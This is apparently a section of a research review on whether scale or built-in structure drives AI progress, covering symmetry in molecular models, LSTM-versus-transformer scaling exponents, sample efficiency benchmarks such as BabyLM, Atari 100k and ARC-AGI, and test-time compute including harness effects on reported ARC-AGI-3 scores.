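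Researchers who favour built-in symmetry also give up other structure to scale up. NequIP computes forces as the slope of a predicted energy, which guarantees that a simulation conserves energy. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh predict forces directly because this takes much less compute to train, and suggest restoring energy conservation in a later stage of training.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) helps explain why a transformer can do without a built-in guarantee that it respects a symmetry. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues trained small transformers to classify shapes made of points in space, and varied how many transformed copies of each shape the network saw. The transformers needed only a few copies to learn that shifting, turning or resizing a shape does not change its class. Combinations of these changes were harder to learn on a collection of everyday objects.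 Transformations that distort angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction, needed many more copies, and accuracy was still lower.

The team traced the easy cases to parts that every transformer has. Attention compares points using dot products, which do not change when the whole shape rotates. The trained networks tended to handle shifts by attending to one landmark point and subtracting its position from the others. They handled resizing with a standard layer that rescales its inputs. The learned behaviour also held for larger shifts and changes of size than any in training.

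A transformer's design already suits the symmetries most common in science, so a transformer with augmentation is a poor example of a network with no built-in structure. Santos-Escriche and colleagues conclude that augmentation substitutes for built-in structure better with some symmetries than with others. Their networks had only two layers with one attention unit each, so the ranking of symmetries may change in larger networks. A developer whose domain has an unusual symmetry has more reason to build it in than one who needs only rotations.

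### The cost of a wrong symmetry

Building structure into a model helps only if the data has that structure. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this on a flat ring whose points carry one of two labels in a repeating pattern. Adly set the number of repeats, from 1 to 12, so the size of the symmetry group was known exactly. The symmetric network averaged its answers over all the rotations of a point that leave its label unchanged. A control network averaged over the same number of rotations, but at 0.7 times the correct spacing.

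With 12 repeats, the symmetric network reached 80 per cent accuracy after 400 examples, and an ordinary network of the same size did so after 6,400. This sixteenfold saving is close to the predicted twelvefold saving. Adly also measured how the saving grew with group size across all the groups. A rate of 1 means that doubling the group doubles the saving, as the theory predicts, and a negative rate means that the network does worse relative to the ordinary one as the group grows. The rate was 1.28 for the symmetric network and −0.77 for the wrongly spaced one.

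These estimates are uncertain. The cautious uncertainty range for the symmetric network runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more finely spaced dataset sizes gave −0.82, with a range too wide to be useful. The range for the wrong symmetry, −1.93 to 1.48, also includes zero, so only the central estimate supports the finding that a wrong symmetry is worse than none. The experiment does support the finding that the correct symmetry is better than the wrong one. Adly calls the study exploratory and chose the main measure after seeing the first results.

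The falling objects in Brehmer's experiment show how building in a wrong symmetry can harm a model. Their motion is symmetric under rotation only if gravity rotates with the scene, so the team gave the model the direction of gravity as an input. Without that input, an equivariant model would have to treat a scene and its upside-down copy alike, and it could not learn which way things fall from any amount of data. False structure like this raises the floor in the scaling formula, which more scale cannot lower.

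Adly also found that an ordinary network matched the symmetric one exactly if it averaged over the correct rotations both in training and when making predictions. The two networks then do the same computation, so building in the symmetry saves training examples but not compute. This result applies to networks that average only their final answer, not to designs such as eSEN, which respect the symmetry at every internal step. That limit is consistent with the small gain Ngo and Ravanbakhsh got from averaging at the end.

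### From LSTMs to transformers

Language has no symmetry as exact as rotation. Rewording a sentence often preserves its meaning, but no precise rule describes when it does. The designer of a language model can therefore choose only the general layout of the network, and one change of layout seems to have raised the exponent.

Before transformers, most language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries what it has read in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on web text, at sizes from 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate for each size, took the best loss at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the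 remainder.

The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a transformer. According to the fitted curves, a transformer needs a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs. This advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, so at 10²² FLOPs the transformer needs only about 1/340 as much. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an earlier study of speech by Droppo and Elibol, in which transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs.

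Later refinements did not have this effect. When the team undid four changes made to transformers since 2017, the exponent was almost the same, at 0.089. Replacing the usual optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, did not noticeably change the slope either. Most single improvements saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. The separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7-fold at small scale, but all the changes together saved 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's estimate that better recipes since 2019 have saved a little under fourfold is consistent with small, constant gains.

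Hestness and colleagues were therefore right about most design changes, but not all. The transformer case also supports a version of Sutton's argument. Whether a restriction is true of the domain matters more than whether a person put it there. The LSTM's fixed memory is a restriction that does not hold for language, and removing it gave a more general network with a steeper curve. Rotational symmetry does hold for molecules, and building it into a model never made the compute curve clearly flatter.

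### Algorithmic progress that depends on compute

Gundlach and colleagues used these exponents to reinterpret the history of language models. An earlier estimate was that algorithms improved 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.8-fold a year, close to the rate that Ord cites. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale, even after adding estimates from other work for better data and tokenization.

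They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for notable models of 2023, and found a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352-fold, and moving from Kaplan's split of a compute budget to Chinchilla's contributed 3.7-fold. Both gains grow with compute. Changes that helped equally at all scales contributed 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where successive multipliers add up, the two scale-dependent changes made up 88 per cent of the progress.

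The total is very uncertain because it extends a curve from small models by about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is up to a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that most of the progress depended on scale is more robust and held under each of these changes to the exponents.

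The result partly supports and partly contradicts the claim that only scale gives finer resolution. The transformer was a new design, and extra compute would not have turned an LSTM into one. But most of its value appears only at large scale, so a small laboratory that adopted the same ideas benefited much less than a large one. A forecaster who adds a fixed yearly gain from algorithms to a yearly gain from compute may be counting some progress twice, and should expect algorithmic gains to slow if compute stops growing.

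The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year as budgets grow, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a constant factor of two, which means no yearly progress.

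## Learning from fewer examples and computing longer per answer

Built-in symmetry and well-chosen data somewhat reduce the number of examples a model needs, but language models still need thousands of times more words than people do. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard between 6 million and 60 million words, and that a well-read 20-year-old has taken in up to about 400 million. Chinchilla trained on about a trillion tokens, roughly 2,500 times the 20-year-old's total and up to 170,000 times the child's. The gap has since widened. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person takes in about 200 million by adulthood.

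People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that only more data gives finer resolution, because they appear to have higher sample efficiency, meaning they learn more from each example. But comparing them with models this way is fair only if people learn mainly from words.

### What a word count leaves out

Evolution shaped the brain before a child heard anything. Frank notes that infants may start with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or with wiring that makes it quick to learn. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have passed on anything like the parameters of a large model, but it could have supplied a good design and good learning rules.

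Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. Yann LeCun uses this to argue that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. In an interview reported by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. That is about as much as all the public text on the internet. By this count, the child has no advantage in sample efficiency. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so 100 terabytes of it probably contain far less new information than 100 terabytes of text. Children born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't explain the whole gap.

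Frank's other explanation for the gap is interaction. Adults simplify their speech for a child, talk about what is in front of them both, and answer when the child speaks. A model in pretraining gets text that people wrote for other readers. Part of the gap may also come from testing, since psychologists give children simple tasks with a lot of help, while researchers usually test models on complex questions.

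Driving raises the same difficulty. A writer for the publication Transformer needed 50 supervised hours, perhaps 1,500 miles, to qualify for a licence in Florida, whereas Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. But the writer, then a teenager, had already spent 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do.

### What models learn from 10 million words

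The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, fixes the number of training words so that only the method can vary. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model reads, counting repeats, to ten times the track's word limit. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that no child hears the same sentences dozens of times, and that unlimited repeats favour teams with more computers.

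One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual people score about 90 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best BabyLM model it reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. A plain GPT-2 design scored only 75 per cent after 100 million words, so GPT-BERT did better on this test with a tenth of the data.

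The 81 per cent score slightly overstates the method's performance. GPT-BERT's developers took a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger model, and the contest did not yet limit how many times a model could train on the same text. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that the organisers' own version of GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words under the new limit, scored 71.66 per cent.

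More words still helped GPT-BERT, whose error rate fell from 19 to 14 per cent when its training text grew from 10 million to 100 million words, an exponent of about 0.13. At that rate it would need about 1.3 billion words to match an individual person, some 20 times what a five-year-old in a talkative family has heard. This is only a rough estimate, because two points can't establish a slope.

Grammar is also what small models do best. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples. Such models barely beat chance at forming questions, whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what 20 children heard at home. A GPT-2 trained on one family's transcripts, 142,000 tokens on average, scored 55 per cent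 on a grammar test, and one trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67 per cent. Both scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on a test of everyday knowledge.

The way adults talk to children does not seem to explain the gap either. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They conclude that these models and children learn in importantly different ways. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organise the challenge, are more optimistic. They hold that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in the way a child does.

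Progress in the 10-million-word track is now slow. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an autonomous AI research system to build the model that led the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026. The model was trained partly on short restatements of the source text. It averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from another team.

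### More computation with the same data

In the two word-limited tracks of 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and score. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) helps explain why. Gülbahar and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 million to 100 million words. Training loss kept falling as the models grew, but test scores often stopped rising or fell because the larger models were overfitting. The best size depended on the test. Grammar scores levelled off at smaller sizes, while scores on a test of the properties of things, such as animals, kept improving with size.

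They then separated computation from size by passing each token through the same block of the network many times, which adds computation but almost no parameters. With 27.6 million parameters, the average score on three tests rose to a peak of 46.2 when the block ran 16 times, then dropped slightly. The best ordinary transformer trained on the same text scored 45.1. When trained on 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters had a better average than an ordinary one with 1.2 billion. These gains are modest, and Gülbahar and colleagues aim to make compute useful when data has run out, not to reduce the amount of compute needed.

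### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because a person and a program can have the same amount of practice. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 decisions, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 per cent equals the score of random play, and 100 per cent equals that of a human tester who practised for about two hours. The program learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to higher rewards. DeepMind's DQN, which made Atari a standard test, played each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days.

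EfficientZero (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a better algorithm could learn from little data. It learned to predict how a game would respond to its actions and used those predictions to plan ahead. After two hours of play per game, its average score was about 190 per cent of the human tester's, though a few very high scores raised that average.

Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar level without planning, largely by using a bigger network. When the team widened the networks of earlier programs, scores soon peaked, because a large network trained on little data fits its early experience too closely. Their program, BBF, also resets much of its network at intervals, uses strong weight decay and changes how far ahead it looks as training goes on. With those changes, scores kept rising as the network grew. The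 gains came from combining larger networks with better algorithms, while the amount of play stayed fixed. BBF still scored below the human tester on about half of the games, and it used more computation to learn from less data, since it trained on the same recorded play many times. The human tester also started with knowledge that BBF lacked, such as what ladders and keys are for.

### Tiny networks trained on puzzles

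Puzzles have produced some of the most striking results with little data. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from a few examples. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), or HRM, has 27 million parameters and was not pretrained. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 7 million parameters, depending on the puzzle. Both models repeatedly feed a draft answer back into the same small network to improve it.

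| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 55% | 87% |
| Large mazes | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 | 5% | 8% |

For a short time, these scores on ARC-AGI were higher than those of many language models with thousands of times as many parameters. Making TRM larger lowered its Sudoku score from 87 per cent with two layers to about 80 per cent with four.

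The training sets are larger than they seem. For Sudoku, the developers trained on 1,000 puzzles but shuffled the digits and rows of each in 1,000 ways, which keeps the puzzles valid. Each ARC task appeared in up to about 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions, and the final output was chosen by a vote among the model's answers to them. People had to know which changes keep a puzzle valid, so part of the saving in examples comes from the same kind of knowledge as built-in symmetry. The ARC models also trained on the worked examples from the tasks they were later tested on. The rules allow this, but a new task means training again.

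ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, tested HRM in August 2025, and the model scored 32 per cent on tasks HRM's developers had not seen. Replacing its two-level design with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Most of the performance came from repeatedly improving drafts and from augmentation, and 300 augmented versions of each task worked nearly as well as 1,000.

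The main criticism is that each network solves only one kind of puzzle. TRM's best Sudoku network did badly on mazes, and neither model can process or generate text. For a funder working in a narrow, exact domain whose valid transformations are known, these results are strong evidence that large scale is unnecessary. They are much weaker evidence for language, which has no such exact transformations.

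### Test-time compute

A developer can also spend more computation on each answer after training ends, which researchers call test-time compute. The simplest way is to sample many answers to the same question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to a hypothetical test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, on which a single attempt succeeds 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent of the time.

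| Attempts per question | Easy | Medium | Hard | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The chance of failing any one question falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Over the whole test, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of points, because it makes a new group of harder questions solvable. Novikov's learner showed the same pattern with increasingly rare cases.

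*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts at fixing real software bugs. A language model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt per bug, and produced at least one correct fix for 56 per cent with 250 attempts per bug. The user needs a way to recognize the right answer, such as running tests. Without one, a majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common.

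Another way is to let the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so that it can break a problem into steps and correct its mistakes. Developers teach this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the steps in its successful solutions more likely. Dwarkesh Podcast describes this as a way of making synthetic data. Training can take hundreds to thousands of attempts per problem. Developers still need pretraining and many worked examples from human experts, because reinforcement learning only works if the model already has some chance of success.

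OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, o1, reported that accuracy on a hard mathematics exam rose roughly with the logarithm of test-time compute. With one answer per question, o1 scored 74 per cent. A vote over 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, so 64 times the compute removed about a third of the errors, which is an exponent of 0.10. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a trained scoring program raised the score to 93 per cent. The exam has only 15 questions, so the figures are rough. On a larger test, ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the compute, which roughly halved its errors and gives a similar exponent of 0.13.

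These exponents are about as small as the ones for pretraining, so adding test-time compute is still scaling in that sense. But a developer who has run out of new text can use it to improve answers without making the model larger.

Whether to spend more compute on training or on each answer depends largely on how many answers people will want. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent, and that either 49 times the training compute or 49 times the compute per answer would give the same improvement. The larger training run costs an extra $4.8 billion once, while longer answers cost an extra 48 cents each, so longer answers are cheaper for up to 10 billion answers. A drug company with a few thousand hard questions should pay for longer answers, while a chatbot maker might prefer the larger training run.

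### ARC-AGI and GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI was meant to resist scaling. Large language models scored close to zero on it for years, and GPT-4o reached only about 5 per cent in 2024, before o3's jump. ARC-AGI-2 did not last as long. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best entry in its public contest, which limits compute, scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per task, while the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20. By 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

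ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The test therefore measures how much experience a player needs with a game, which is much closer to sample efficiency than a score for correct answers is.

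OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, in a table that also listed 7.8 per cent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different tests, because OpenAI had changed the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both the standard harness and the new one, called the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.

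| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In a like-for-like comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, but OpenAI credits it to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from scale.

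The gap between the two harnesses is easier to interpret because the model is the same. Letting it keep its earlier reasoning raised the best score by 37 points with no more data, parameters or training compute. On the games that both versions solved, the Provider Adapter also used 49 per cent fewer tokens. For this model, remembering what it had worked out helped more than thinking for longer. With the standard harness, raising the effort from low to medium added 21 points, but raising it from extra high to maximum added only 3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same levelling off as typical of reasoning models. The standard run with the most thinking was the cheapest, probably because a player who understands a game finishes it in fewer moves.

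OpenAI says its two changes to the harness better match real-world use and do not target the benchmark. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should work with the standard harness, but it treats both results as valid answers to different questions and now publishes both.

### Fewer moves than a person, far more training

In a run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage over AI in action efficiency. ARC Prize's replays show that Astra wrote compact notes, in its own shorthand, on the position of objects and the rules of each game, and used them to plan. This result is evidence against the claim that large language models cannot learn something new from a little experience.

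The action count leaves out everything Astra learned before its first game. A comparison of total experience should include the training data, and by that measure a person is still tens of thousands of times more efficient, at least in words. Dwarkesh Podcast argues that sample efficiency in training probably hasn't improved much in recent years, and that models got better mostly through more and better data. The evidence is indirect. Rivals catch up with the leading models within months, which would be hard if progress came from secret training methods. Data is much easier to copy, because rivals can query a public model.

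The two kinds of efficiency are linked, because transformers gain the ability to learn from examples in a prompt through large-scale training. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding by Olsson and colleagues that the attention patterns behind this ability develop only after a model has seen 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. That is more than ten times what a person takes in by adulthood, and their BabyLM models were too small to learn reliably from examples in a prompt. So scale can replace examples in a new domain, but only after a developer has trained a model at that scale on general data. A laboratory with 200 examples of a rare disease may get good results by giving them to a large general model, even though training a small model on those 200 examples would fail.

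ARC-AGI-3 also suits this kind of learning. Its games are deterministic and each has a fixed goal, so one careful experiment can establish a rule. When measurements are noisy, even a clever learner has to repeat its experiments. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize says Astra's score is not proof of general intelligence.

People are ahead on price, another measure of efficiency. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people to finish more than 1,000 games.

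Nobody has yet built a model that reads only as much as a person does and then learns new games as quickly as a person. The leading 2026 entries to BabyLM's smallest track are far from doing so. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, such as how to use common objects, Yang and colleagues list scores between 36 and 41 per cent, while guessing would score 37.5.
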